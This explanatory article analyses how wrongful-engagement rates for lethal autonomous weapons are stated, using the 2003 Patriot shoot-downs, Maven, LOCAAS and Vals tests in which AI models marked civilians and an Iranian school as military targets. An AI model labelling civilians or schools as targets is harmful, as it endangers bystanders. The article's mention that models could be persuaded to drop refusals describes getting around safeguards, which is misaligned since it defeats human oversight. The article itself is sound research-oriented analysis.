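# Stating failure rates for lethal autonomous weapons: units of measurement and campaign totals

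## What counts as a wrongful engagement and how a failure rate is built

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Early forms include the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and fires on incoming missiles and aircraft. They also include loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harpy and HAROP, which stay over an area and search for targets. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), militaries have so far used such systems mainly where there are few civilians, but machine learning will probably widen the range of targets and locations.

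How often a lethal autonomous weapon attacks the wrong thing is usually stated as a failure rate, the number of failures divided by the amount of use. Use can be measured in at least four ways (judgements about objects, attacks, flights or hours of searching), and the choice can change the apparent danger a hundredfold or more. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires officials to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels", but the definition attaches no number or unit to that phrase. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026, so the 2023 wording may since have changed.

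### One munition from launch to attack

In an invented example, a crew launches a loitering munition, which flies once and destroys itself on impact, towards a district where they expect enemy tanks. Beforehand they load a target profile, which describes what to attack in terms the sensors can measure, such as a tracked vehicle of a certain size with a turret. Sari reports that most writers assume autonomous weapons only match sensor data against a profile that people have set, and do not choose their own kinds of target. Over four hours of searching, the munition meets a tractor, two buses, a parked digger and dozens of other vehicles, and its software compares each with the profile. The fiftieth vehicle matches, and the munition dives.

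This flight contributes one sortie, four loitering hours, fifty target decisions and one engagement. The sortie begins at launch and ends with the dive, or with an empty tank if the munition finds nothing. Loitering hours run from the munition's arrival over the district until it attacks or leaves, so they exclude transit. Each vehicle adds one target decision, whether the answer is yes or no, and only the dive adds an engagement.

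The target decision is the hardest of the four to define, because a camera may classify the same tractor thirty times a second. A developer who counted every frame would multiply the number of decisions by hundreds or thousands and reduce the error rate proportionally, without any change in the munition's behavior. The sensible convention is to count one decision for each object the munition encounters, however many images it uses.

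### What to count as a failure

The Department of Defense defines "failure" broadly, as any loss of intended function, with causes that include coding errors, jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield conditions. A failure rate needs a narrower definition. A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that the weapon should not have attacked, such as a civilian, a friendly aircraft or a surrendering soldier. Passing over a proper target counts as a missed target, and an engine failure or a warhead that does not explode counts as a mechanical malfunction. If a munition loses power and falls on a farmhouse, any deaths are also attributed to a malfunction, because the weapon did not select the farmhouse as a target or attack it.

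Wrongful engagements trade off against missed targets. If designers make the software require stronger evidence before declaring a target, it will attack fewer buses but overlook more tanks. A munition that never attacked would commit no wrongful engagements but would be useless, and the department's definition expressly excludes that solution. A single accuracy figure that combines the two errors can therefore improve while the danger to bystanders grows.

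A munition can also match its target profile correctly and still carry out a wrongful engagement. Suppose the crew described their target as a pickup truck with a long tube in the back, and the munition attacked a plumber carrying pipes. A tester who scored the munition against its profile would record a success, but the engagement was wrongful because the plumber was not a proper target. Sari describes target selection under NATO doctrine as a series of filters, from political limits on which sets of targets planners may consider to positive identification just before the attack. An autonomous weapon performs only the last few of these filters and does not catch errors that people make in the earlier ones.

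An enemy may also try to cause such errors. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the department how it was weighing rapid adoption against adversaries' attempts to manipulate these weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. If an enemy tricks a weapon into attacking a friendly vehicle, the attack still counts as a wrongful engagement.

### Harm beside a proper target, and breaches of the law

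Weapons also kill people who were not targeted. If the munition correctly identifies a tank and the blast kills a passer-by, the engagement is not wrongful, because the tank was a proper target. The law of armed conflict treats the passer-by's death under the rule of proportionality, which Sari describes in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* as an absolute limit on the incidental civilian harm that attackers may expect to cause.

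Institutions define wrongful engagements differently. The Department of Defense's term "unintended engagement" covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The research organisation CNA (2018) prefers "inadvertent engagement" and uses it to consider civilian casualties and friendly fire together. Two offices applying these terms to the same campaign could report different totals.

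Three American cases recounted in Hathaway and Khan's *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) show the difference between attacking the wrong object and failing to detect civilians near a proper target. In 2015 a gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 staff and patients. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul, meant for an Islamic State facilitator in a car full of explosives, killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Both were attacks on the wrong object and so wrongful engagements, although people made the decisions. In the 2019 strikes at Baghuz, Syria, the fighters were proper targets, but the commander had received incorrect confirmation that no civilians were in the strike areas. When Hathaway and Khan sort the errors in the US military's civilian casualty files, they likewise separate misidentified targets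 from undetected civilians, secondary explosions, people who walk into the area after the weapon's release and faulty estimates of proportionality.

An attack on the wrong target may be lawful if it results from an honest and reasonable mistake of fact. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target is a duty of conduct, not of result. Attackers must do everything feasible to check, given what they can find out at the time, but they may still be wrong. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, argues more generally that civilian harm does not by itself prove a breach, because obligations depend on the information and resources available at the time. Countries also tolerate different amounts of doubt. Norway's military manual permits an attack only if the person or object is more likely than not a lawful target. Taken alone, that standard would let a force attack whenever it was 60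 per cent sure, and a force that always attacked at exactly that level of confidence would be wrong four times in ten. A lawful campaign may therefore include many mistaken attacks.

A mistaken strike can still be unlawful. Hathaway and Khan find that several international courts have, though inconsistently, accepted recklessness as criminal intent, which would cover some of the strikes that governments attribute to error. The Kunduz case remains in dispute on this point. The American investigators blamed human errors, compounded by failures of process and equipment, while MSF alleged a grave violation of the law. The law-review article *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* (the UCMJ is the American code of military justice) criticizes the investigators for citing no authority for treating "human errors" as something other than a violation. Wrongful engagements are a better basis for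 a failure rate than unlawful ones because they depend on what the object was, which somebody can often establish afterwards. Lawfulness depends on what people knew and did in each case, and lawyers may never agree on it.

### Failures divided by exposure

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, meaning the number of decisions, engagements, sorties or hours in which a failure could occur. Analysts can choose either part badly.

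CNA cites a study in which early self-driving cars were five times more likely than conventional ones to be in a crash, but were never at fault. The numerator of their failure rate is therefore zero if only at-fault crashes count, while counting all crashes makes the cars look dangerous. Counting only unlawful engagements would similarly make an autonomous weapon look safer than it is. The numerator also depends on who classifies the deaths. For Baghuz, US Central Command reported sixteen fighters and four civilians killed, and did not include another sixty confirmed dead in the civilian count.

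The denominator causes at least as much confusion. It should count only occasions on which the failure could have happened. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system had classified each aircraft as a missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reproduces a Pentagon advisory board's totals of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties for the first thirty days of combat. Two shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which sounds excellent, while two against nine missile attacks sounds appalling. Neither denominator is right, because many of those sorties presumably never came near a Patriot battery, and a missile attack is not an occasion for mistaking an aircraft. A better denominator would be the number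 of times a battery had a friendly aircraft on its radar and classified it.

Exposure can also be counted in demands or measured in time. A demand is an occasion when a system has to work, as an airbag does in a collision. The probability of failure per demand is a number without units between 0 and 1. Target decisions and engagements are demands, and a whole sortie can be treated as one long demand. A rate over time is a number of failures per hour, and it can exceed 1, since a bad smoke alarm may go off falsely three times in an hour. Rates over time suit failures that the passing of time brings on, such as engine trouble. They need more caution for wrongful engagements, because time alone does not cause them. The munition's hourly rate will differ between an empty desert, where there is almost nothing to mistake for a tank, and a market town, where there is a great deal, even though its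 software is the same.

### From a rate to an expected number and a chance

The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the exposure. At one wrongful engagement per 1,000 target decisions, a campaign with 3,000 decisions has an expected number of three. This is a long-run average, so it need not be a whole number. An expected number of 0.2 means roughly one wrongful engagement for every five campaigns of that size. The calculation is valid whether or not the errors are independent, as long as the rate is the right average for the conditions.

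Unlike the expected number of failures, the chance of having none depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose the munition has a 1 per cent chance of error at each decision, and an error at one decision does not change the chance of error at another. The probabilities of avoiding error at each decision can then be multiplied, so the chance of making 100 decisions without error is 0.99^100, or about 0.366. The expected number of errors in 100 decisions is exactly one, but more than a third of such runs contain none because others contain two or more. Weapons that share software or operate in the same weather may err together, which can make this calculation badly wrong.

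If *n* independent decisions each have an error probability of *m*/*n*, the expected number of errors is *m* and the chance of no error is (1 − *m*/*n*)^*n*. When there are thousands of decisions, this is very close to e^(−*m*), where e is about 2.718. This is a case of the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* events is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. In the example just given, *m* is 1, and the approximation gives 0.368, compared with the exact figure of 0.366. A force that expects three wrongful engagements has about a 5 per cent chance of having none. The same formula converts an hourly failure rate into a probability. At a constant 0.001 failures per hour, a flight with four hours of loitering has *m* = 0.004, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−0.004), or about 0.4 per cent.

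### "99.9 per cent reliable"

Suppose the maker of the invented munition advertises it as 99.9 per cent reliable, and an army flies it 1,000 times. On each flight it loiters for four hours and makes an average of fifty target decisions, nearly all about non-targets (things that are not proper targets on that mission). One flight in five ends in an attack, right or wrong, so there are 200 engagements. If the missing 0.1 per cent refers to wrongful engagements, it can be read in four ways. The last column assumes independence.

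| Meaning of the 0.1 per cent | Exposure in 1,000 sorties | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 target decisions | 50,000 decisions | 50 | practically zero |
| 1 per 1,000 loitering hours | 4,000 hours | 4 | 2 per cent |
| 1 per 1,000 sorties | 1,000 sorties | 1 | 37 per cent |
| 1 per 1,000 engagements | 200 engagements | 0.2 | 82 per cent |

The same claim, "99.9 per cent reliable", could describe a weapon that will probably harm nobody by mistake in the whole campaign or one that makes a quarter of its attacks on the wrong object. The expected numbers of wrongful engagements differ by a factor of 250, and the wording doesn't favour any one reading. The maker may not have meant any of the four. In ordinary engineering usage, the claim could just as well mean that 999 in 1,000 munitions fly and detonate as designed, in which case a buyer would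 learn nothing from it about wrongful engagements.

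## Rates per target decision and per engagement

A failure rate per target decision and a failure rate per engagement can describe the same wrongful attacks. An analyst can calculate one from the other only if they know what kinds of object the weapon met and in what proportions. If a weapon meets thousands of buses and very few tanks, many of its attacks will be on buses even if it rarely mistakes a bus for a tank.

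### The four outcomes of a decision

Each target decision has four possible outcomes, because the object is either a proper target or a non-target and the weapon either attacks it or passes over it. Engineers count these outcomes in a table called a confusion matrix. The one below is for a hypothetical weapon that met 100 proper targets and 1,000 non-targets, and attacked 90 per cent of the proper targets and 0.1 per cent of the non-targets.

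| Object met | Attacked | Passed over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper target | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Non-target | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Total | 91 | 1,009 | 1,100 |

The top row gives the probability of attacking a real target, here 90/100, which engineers call the hit rate (*h*). The second row gives the probability of attacking a non-target, here 1/1,000 (*f*). Both describe the weapon's performance per decision. The "Attacked" column gives the rate per engagement. One of the 91 attacks was wrongful, so the wrongful share of engagements is 1/91, or about 1.1 per cent.

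People use "error rate per decision" for at least three numbers in this table. The first is *f*, 1 in 1,000. The second is wrongful engagements over all decisions, 1 in 1,100, which is close to *f* whenever non-targets greatly outnumber targets. The third is all errors over all decisions, 11 in 1,100 or 1 per cent, and most of these errors are missed tanks. A specification that gives a per-decision rate should therefore state which row of the matrix the rate comes from.

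Real systems can have more than two actions. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI models directed a team of defending agents against approaching drones, some of them civilian. The models could order the agents to capture a drone or to "neutralize" it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged one civilian quadcopter harmless and sent two agents to capture it, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano sent the nearest agent to neutralize it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash misjudged the same drone as hostile but still chose capture. All three models confused civilian and hostile drones at least once. A few small models tested on a handful of pictures provide too little evidence to estimate how often such errors happen, but the results show that a wrong classification and a wrongful engagement are separate events. For a weapon that can also wait, or refer the object to a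 person, the matrix needs a column for each action.

### One truck and six hundred images

The numbers in a confusion matrix depend on what counts as one decision. Counting one decision per object is easy when the weapon sees a vehicle once and leaves it behind. It is harder when a munition circles a parked delivery truck for twenty seconds while its camera takes thirty images a second. The software classifies every image, so it makes 600 classifications of one truck. Suppose it mistakes such trucks for tanks in 0.1 per cent of images.

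If the errors were independent from image to image, and a single wrong image were enough to start an attack, the truck would escape with probability 0.999^600, or about 55 per cent, and the munition would attack about 45 per cent of such trucks. If the errors were completely dependent, so that the software got all 600 images of a truck either right or wrong, the munition would attack 0.1 per cent of them. The same error rate per image can therefore produce attack rates that differ by a factor of 450. Real cases lie between these extremes because images of one truck share the same light, angle and paintwork, so their errors are partly dependent.

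Designers usually make the software wait for several images to agree. This helps a great deal when errors are independent from image to image, but not when they are completely dependent. The error rate per image, however precisely measured, is therefore not enough to calculate the danger to the truck. A tester has to run the whole procedure, from first sight to attack or departure, on many different trucks and count how many it attacks, treating each run as one decision.

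Counting one decision per object ignores how long the munition watched each object. A truck it watches for an hour has more chances of being mistaken for a tank than a truck it glimpses for two seconds, yet each adds one decision to the total. A tester should therefore report viewing time as a condition of the test, like weather or altitude. Counting images would be no improvement, since it would treat an hour of nearly identical pictures as more than a hundred thousand separate tests.

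It is reasonable to count a second decision when a munition flies off and returns to the same truck ten minutes later, because the light and angle have changed and the munition could attack this time. The flight plan should determine what counts as a return. If the munition's tracking software did, a bad tracker that lost the truck and found it again every few seconds would add dozens of correct decisions and lower the munition's failure rate per decision. When two munitions each examine the truck, they make two decisions, because either could attack it.

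### From the decision rates to the wrongful share

Suppose a weapon meets *T* targets, and *r* non-targets for every target. It attacks *hT* of the targets and *frT* of the non-targets, so its engagements number *hT* + *frT*. Dividing the wrongful ones by the total cancels *T* and leaves

wrongful share = *fr* / (*h* + *fr*).

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, the rule for working back from evidence to the probability of its cause. The number of targets cancels out, leaving only the ratio *r*. For the weapon in the table above, with *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.001, the formula gives the following.

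| Non-targets met per target | Right attacks per 1,000 targets | Wrongful attacks per 1,000 targets | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| 10 | 900 | 10 | 1.1 per cent |
| 100 | 900 | 100 | 10 per cent |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 53 per cent |
| 10,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 92 per cent |

The software is the same in every row. Half the attacks are wrongful when *r* equals *h*/*f*, which is 900 here. At higher values of *r*, an object the weapon declares a target is probably not one, so attacking based on the match alone would fail even Norway's more-likely-than-not standard.

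The ratio can also change during a campaign. If a district holds 100 tanks and 10,000 other vehicles, about one attack in ten will be wrongful at first. Once the force has destroyed ninety of the tanks, or the enemy has hidden them, ten remain among the same 10,000 vehicles, and more than half of new attacks will be wrongful. Commanders who judged the weapon by its early record would greatly underestimate its later rate of wrongful attacks.

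A single accuracy figure does not separate missed targets from attacks on non-targets. Suppose a weapon encounters 100 tanks that are targets and 100,000 other vehicles that are not. If it misses ten tanks and attacks 100 of the other vehicles, it makes 110 errors in 100,100 decisions and is 99.89 per cent accurate. A weapon that never attacked anything would make only 100 errors, by missing every tank, and would score slightly higher.

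The same problem affects the confidence score that recognition software attaches to its answers. Developers often train and test such software on image sets with roughly as many targets as non-targets. On a set like that, 99.9 per cent of the example weapon's attacks would be correct, and a score calibrated on it would show that figure. The score would be far too high in a town where the weapon encountered a thousand non-targets for each tank, unless somebody corrected it for the new ratio.

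Rearranging the formula gives the value of *f* that a force would need in order to keep the wrongful share below some limit *w*:

*f* ≤ *hw* / (*r*(1 − *w*)).

To keep the wrongful share to 1 per cent, with 1,000 non-targets per target and a hit rate of 90 per cent, *f* must be about 0.000009, or one wrongful attack for every 110,000 non-targets. The example weapon's rate is 110 times higher. Improving the hit rate does little in these conditions. If the example weapon attacked every tank and was otherwise unchanged, its wrongful share would fall only from 53 to 50 per cent.

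The formula also quantifies the trade-off with missed targets. Suppose a stricter setting cuts *f* from 0.001 to 0.0001 and the hit rate from 90 to 70 per cent, so that the weapon overlooks another twenty tanks in every hundred. The wrongful share falls from 53 to 12.5 per cent at 1,000 non-targets per target, but only from about 1.1 to 0.14 per cent at ten. Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile therefore depends on where the force will use the weapon.

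The formula also connects two of the readings of "99.9 per cent reliable". Under one reading, 50 of the munition's 200 engagements were wrongful, or 25 per cent. If its hit rate was 90 per cent, the 150 correct attacks imply that its 50,000 decisions included about 167 real targets, or roughly one for every 300 non-targets. An army that knew only the 25 per cent figure would need that ratio to calculate the error rate per decision.

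All of this treats *f* as one number, although it is an average over very different objects. Suppose that for each tank, a weapon meets 990 cars, which it attacks one time in 10,000, and ten armoured ambulances, which it attacks one time in ten. On average it will attack 0.1 cars and one ambulance, so ambulances make up 1 per cent of the non-targets and about 90 per cent of the wrongful engagements. The average value of *f* is 0.0011, almost the same as in the example above. If the weapon moved to a sector with twice as many ambulances, the average would nearly double. A test using only cars would have missed the danger to ambulances. A useful per-decision rate therefore comes with a breakdown by type of object, and the types that most resemble the target matter most.

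### The Patriot record in several units

The Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 had a very small error rate per friendly flight, but a large share of their engagements were wrongful. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted eleven engagements by American batteries. Nine were against ballistic missiles. The other two shot down a Tornado, which the system had misclassified as a radar-seeking missile, and an F/A-18, which it had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing three aircrew. Hawley, of the Army Research Laboratory, called this 18 per cent rate unacceptable. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, had requested the assessment because of the rate.

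Calculating larger denominators also requires the number of batteries. The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon advisory board whose totals Brookings reproduces, put it at about 60, up to 40 of them American. The simplest way to count the occasions for error is to pair each of the 41,000 flights in the thirty days of combat with every battery, which gives 2.46 million pairs.

| Unit of exposure | Shoot-downs and exposure | Rate |
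|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US batteries | 2 in 11 | 18 per cent |
| Days of duty by US batteries | 2 in at most 1,200 | at least 1 in 600 |
| Coalition flights | 2 in 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Pairs of flight and battery | 2 in at most 2.46 million | at least 1 in 1.23 million |

The number of pairs is only an upper limit on the number of encounters, because it assumes that every aircraft passed within view of every battery, and many must have flown nowhere near most of them. The error rate per encounter is therefore higher than one in 1.23 million. Since American crews fired both times, a stricter count would include only American batteries, which lowers the limit to 1.64 million pairs and raises the minimum rate to one in 820,000. The board published only a summary of its classified report, and the summary doesn't give the number of friendly aircraft that batteries tracked and classified.

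The board wrote that possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units were "in the millions", so that even very improbable failures could lead to shoot-downs. It did not define an observation. A radar detects the same aircraft repeatedly, as the camera does the truck, and counting each detection would make the denominator far larger than the number of pairs without making anybody safer.

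Press accounts have also put the Patriot record at three in twelve, or 25 per cent, probably by adding a third incident to both numbers in Hawley's two in eleven. The board lists this incident among the "fratricide incidents" (attacks on one's own side). The crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed to be an enemy missile site. The incident belongs in a count of friendly fire involving Patriot, but not in a failure rate for Patriot's own engagements, because the Patriot did not fire on the aircraft. Two in eleven is the right figure for that rate.

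The rates differ because friendly objects far outnumbered enemy ones. The board put the ratio at about 4,000 to one (41,000 flights divided by nine missiles is nearer 4,600). The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, so the hit rate can be taken as 100 per cent. If each flight counts as one non-target, the formula converts an error rate of one in 20,500 per flight into a wrongful share of 18 per cent. With the same numbers of flights and missiles, a share of 1 per cent would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights, 22 times lower. Perhaps no amount of testing before the war would have shown whether the batteries could achieve that, since a trial with a few hundred friendly aircraft would most likely have produced no errors at either rate.

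The 18 per cent is uncertain because it comes from only eleven engagements. If each engagement independently had the same chance of being wrongful, two in eleven would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 per cent for that chance. One fewer wrongful shoot-down would have halved the rate. The rate describes those thirty days well but is a weak forecast for another war, in which the mix of missiles and aircraft would also differ.

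The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, counting eight of the nine interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable one. It blamed the shoot-downs on a chain of failures and said that there was often too little data to identify exact causes, but it named three shortfalls. Mode IV, the electronic system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which left a battery "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. This approach was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended repairing Mode IV, sharing more data, giving operators more control over firing and creating safe return corridors for aircraft.

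These recommendations affect different terms of the formula. A better identification signal lowers *f*. Corridors that keep friendly aircraft away from the batteries lower *r* without any change to the weapon's software.

Hawley traced the failures beyond the crews to development and training. Operational tests had shown that the automated system sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and the information had not reached operator training. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse the two. Hawley treated the weapon and its crew as one system and found that it was not reliable enough at classifying what it detected. The Patriot rates in the table therefore cover software and people together. They cannot show how often the software alone erred, because crews may have caught some errors before firing, and those would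 not appear in a list of engagements.

### Early recognition figures for Maven

Tests of recognition software can measure decisions that never lead to an attack. The best-known figures concern Maven, an American military system, developed mainly by the software company Palantir, that searches satellite and other data for possible targets. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, US forces had used it to identify targets in the Red Sea and elsewhere. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its rate fell to 30 per cent or below in snow.

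Those numbers describe software from 2024 or earlier, and both recognition models and Maven have changed since. They measure only how often the system recognized a tank that was there, and leave out how often it reported one that wasn't. A force with a hit rate of 30 per cent could therefore still never attack a bus, because a low hit rate doesn't imply frequent false detections.

Even so, a low hit rate can raise the wrongful share. Suppose a weapon with *f* = 0.001 meets 100 non-targets per target. The wrongful share of its engagements is about 11 per cent at a hit rate of 84 per cent, 14 per cent at 60, and 25 per cent at 30. The share rises because the number of correct engagements falls while the number of wrongful ones stays the same. In practice snow would probably change *f* too, but we can't tell from the published figures whether it would raise or lower it.

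### The Vals tests of November 2026

Newer evidence on non-targets comes from Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models and whose customers include parts of the US government. In November 2026 its researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov published tests of 14 current models, mostly general-purpose systems that anyone can buy access to. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes three sets of experiments. In the first, the researchers ran nearly 400 simulations in which models searched drone images for military targets. The scenes resembled the war in Ukraine and contained civilians and civilian infrastructure. In the second, they showed models synthetic images of civilians before and after strikes. The third used real satellite images of a part of southern Iran that includes the town of Minab.

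The satellite test comes closest to a per-decision rate for a known non-target. A primary school in Minab, which a US strike reportedly hit in February 2026, stands beside a military compound. Vals used public photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the photographs show a wall that had separated the school from the compound for years. The researchers asked each model 32 times to identify military targets by drawing boxes or giving coordinates, and sometimes limited it to three targets. They counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

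Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 standard trials (69 per cent). That was double the rate of any model from another company, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. OpenAI's three models never marked it. The rates also changed, sometimes greatly, with how the researchers presented the task, so each figure applies only to its own test condition.

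Thirty-two trials are enough to show that these two rates differ, but not to estimate either one precisely. If the trials were independent, 22 in 32 would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an underlying rate between about 50 and about 80 per cent, and zero in 32 would rule out only rates above about 9 per cent. A model that marked the school in 5 per cent of trials would have about a one in five chance of never marking it in 32. An upper limit of 9 per cent is not reassuring for a weapon that will meet thousands of non-targets.

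The larger limitation is that all 32 trials are about one school. Like the repeated images of the truck, they measure how consistently a model gives the same answer about one object. A rate for schools in general would need many schools, and some, far from any barracks, would presumably be much easier. The 69 per cent is therefore evidence about a hard type of object, like the armoured ambulances above, rather than an estimate of how often Opus 5.5 would mark an arbitrary civilian building. Hard types can still dominate an average. If one non-target in a thousand were a building that a weapon attacked 69 per cent of the time, those buildings alone would contribute 0.00069 to *f*, more than two-thirds of the 0.001 in the worked example.

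Vals reported the drone-image results in another unit, the share of responses in which a model marked at least one target. In the standard condition this was 71 per cent for Opus 5.5, and Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* gives 79 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A response can contain many decisions. In one scene Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians, which would count as 14 wrongful decisions in a confusion matrix but as one response in this measure. The measure would also count a response that marked only an armed soldier, although that answer was correct.

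The response rate also cannot separate poor recognition from unwillingness to answer. A model that refuses to answer and a model that examines the picture and finds nobody to attack both have an *f* of zero on that picture, because neither marks any civilians. But the model that refuses also has a hit rate of zero, and its *f* may rise if somebody persuades or retrains it to answer. Vals found that refusals were infrequent overall.

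Models' willingness to mark targets also changes between versions. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 per cent of responses to satellite images, whereas Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. Over the same period, the rate for Grok, xAI's model line, fell from 44 to 13 per cent. The Vals researchers link the change in Anthropic's models to a January 2026 revision of the constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Comparing two versions a year apart cannot prove that explanation, because Anthropic changed much else between them. But since the rates shifted so much, in both directions, a tester cannot assume that one version's rate applies to the next.

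Vals called its work a simplified experiment and left out military doctrine, legal checks, existing targeting processes and human oversight. The researchers had no access to the versions of models that companies tailor for government. The models marked objects or reported whether people were visible, and did not decide on strikes. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that Vals also considered real-time use difficult because general-purpose models respond slowly and drones have little computing power on board. The researchers thought it a nearer risk that people would use such models to label large amounts of combat video as training data for autonomous weapons. A model's errors about ambulances or schools could then pass into the software of a weapon that never ran the model.

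Anthropic replied that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that it bans users who do such things. Its spokesperson said the tests measured Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation, and that the company was already preparing further safeguards. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and repeated its position that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

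Its point about image recognition is correct, and it limits what the 69 per cent can support. A rate from still pictures is one input to a weapon's wrongful share, because the weapon also has other sensors, other software and perhaps people who check. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that evaluation should cover the whole arrangement of model, data, interface, operators and command, because a model that does acceptably on a static benchmark may behave very differently when people must process thousands of its outputs under pressure. The Patriot shoot-downs support that argument, since the crews who could have overruled the classification had learned to trust it. But to find out how much such checks help, an analyst still needs to compare the whole system's error rate with the model's own, measured on many different non-targets.

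## Rates per sortie and per hour of loitering

The same software will attack more buses over a market town than over a desert, because there are more buses in the town. To convert an error rate per decision into a rate per sortie or per hour, an analyst has to work out how many non-targets the weapon will encounter in a sortie or an hour.

US Air Force researchers worked on this problem around 2000 for the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small munition that the Air Force has since cancelled. LOCAAS would have scanned the ground with a laser radar, identified vehicles with its own recognition software and destroyed itself in attacking one. In *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory*, Schulz (2003) describes LOCAAS and LAM, a similar Army design that would have cruised for 45 minutes, as the typical search munitions of the time.

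### Errors per square kilometre

In a *Supplemental Information Annex* to its programme announcement, the Air Force told contractors how it would score a powered version of LOCAAS. Two of the measures concern recognition. The probability of target report is the number of real targets that the munition correctly declares, divided by the number it had an opportunity to declare, so it is the same as the hit rate *h*. The false target attack rate is the number of non-targets that the munition declares to be targets, divided by the total area searched.

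The false target attack rate counts declarations, not attacks. In many of the tests, an aircraft carried the munition's seeker over the ground and the seeker kept searching after each error, whereas a munition in real use would have ended its flight at the first one. The definitions also count a declaration only at the distance at which the munition would have to commit to an attack. If the software's classification of a truck changed back and forth over 600 images but was correct at that distance, the tester would record no error.

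A "false target" in the annex can be a natural feature, a civilian vehicle or a military vehicle that is not on the mission's target list. An enemy fuel truck therefore adds to the rate when the mission is to find missile launchers, although an attack on it might well be lawful. A force that wanted to know the danger to civilians would need a separate count for them.

An error rate per square kilometre is easier to measure than a rate per decision. It requires only the number of errors and a map of the ground covered, while a rate per decision requires counting the objects the seeker examined and deciding whether a boulder or a garden shed was one of them. But a rate per square kilometre applies only to the ground where it was measured, so the annex required test scenarios for three regions (Southwest Asia, North East Asia and Eastern Europe), each with a stated density and type of clutter.

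The annex specified an average search speed of at least 4 square kilometres a minute, or 240 an hour, and a total search area of more than 50 square kilometres. The laser had to run for at least 20 minutes, long enough to cover 80 square kilometres at the minimum speed. The Air Force kept the required error rates in a classified appendix, so the examples below use 0.005 false declarations per square kilometre, or one for every 200 square kilometres, the lowest value in the published comparisons discussed next. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a seeker's true rate was below 0.005, a tester would need to search about 600 square kilometres without a false declaration, which would take two and a half hours at the minimum speed. The tester would also need to vary the ground, because twelve flights over the same 50 square kilometres would test the seeker on the same objects twelve times.

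### Converting between decisions, area, hours and sorties

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, splits the false target attack rate into two factors:

*α* = *η* × *f*.

Here *α* is the false target attack rate, *η* is the encounter density (the number of non-targets per square kilometre that could be mistaken for targets) and *f* is the chance that the munition attacks a non-target it meets, as in the confusion matrix. With five such objects per square kilometre and an *f* of 0.001, *α* is 0.005 per square kilometre. *α* does not depend on how broadly the analyst defines these objects. Counting every boulder, for example, raises *η* but lowers *f* in proportion, because the number of errors stays the same.

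The munition makes an average of *αA* false declarations over an area *A*. If they occur independently, the chance of none is e^(−*αA*), by the Poisson formula from the first section.

Multiplying an error rate per square kilometre by the area searched per hour gives an error rate per hour. The table converts one error rate per decision into the other units, for a munition that searches 240 square kilometres an hour.

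| Unit | Calculation | False declarations expected |
|---|---|---|
| Non-target met | *f* | 0.001 |
| Square kilometre searched | 0.001 × 5 non-targets | 0.005 |
| Hour of searching | 0.005 × 240 km² | 1.2 |
| Sortie of 50 km² | 0.005 × 50 km² | 0.25 |

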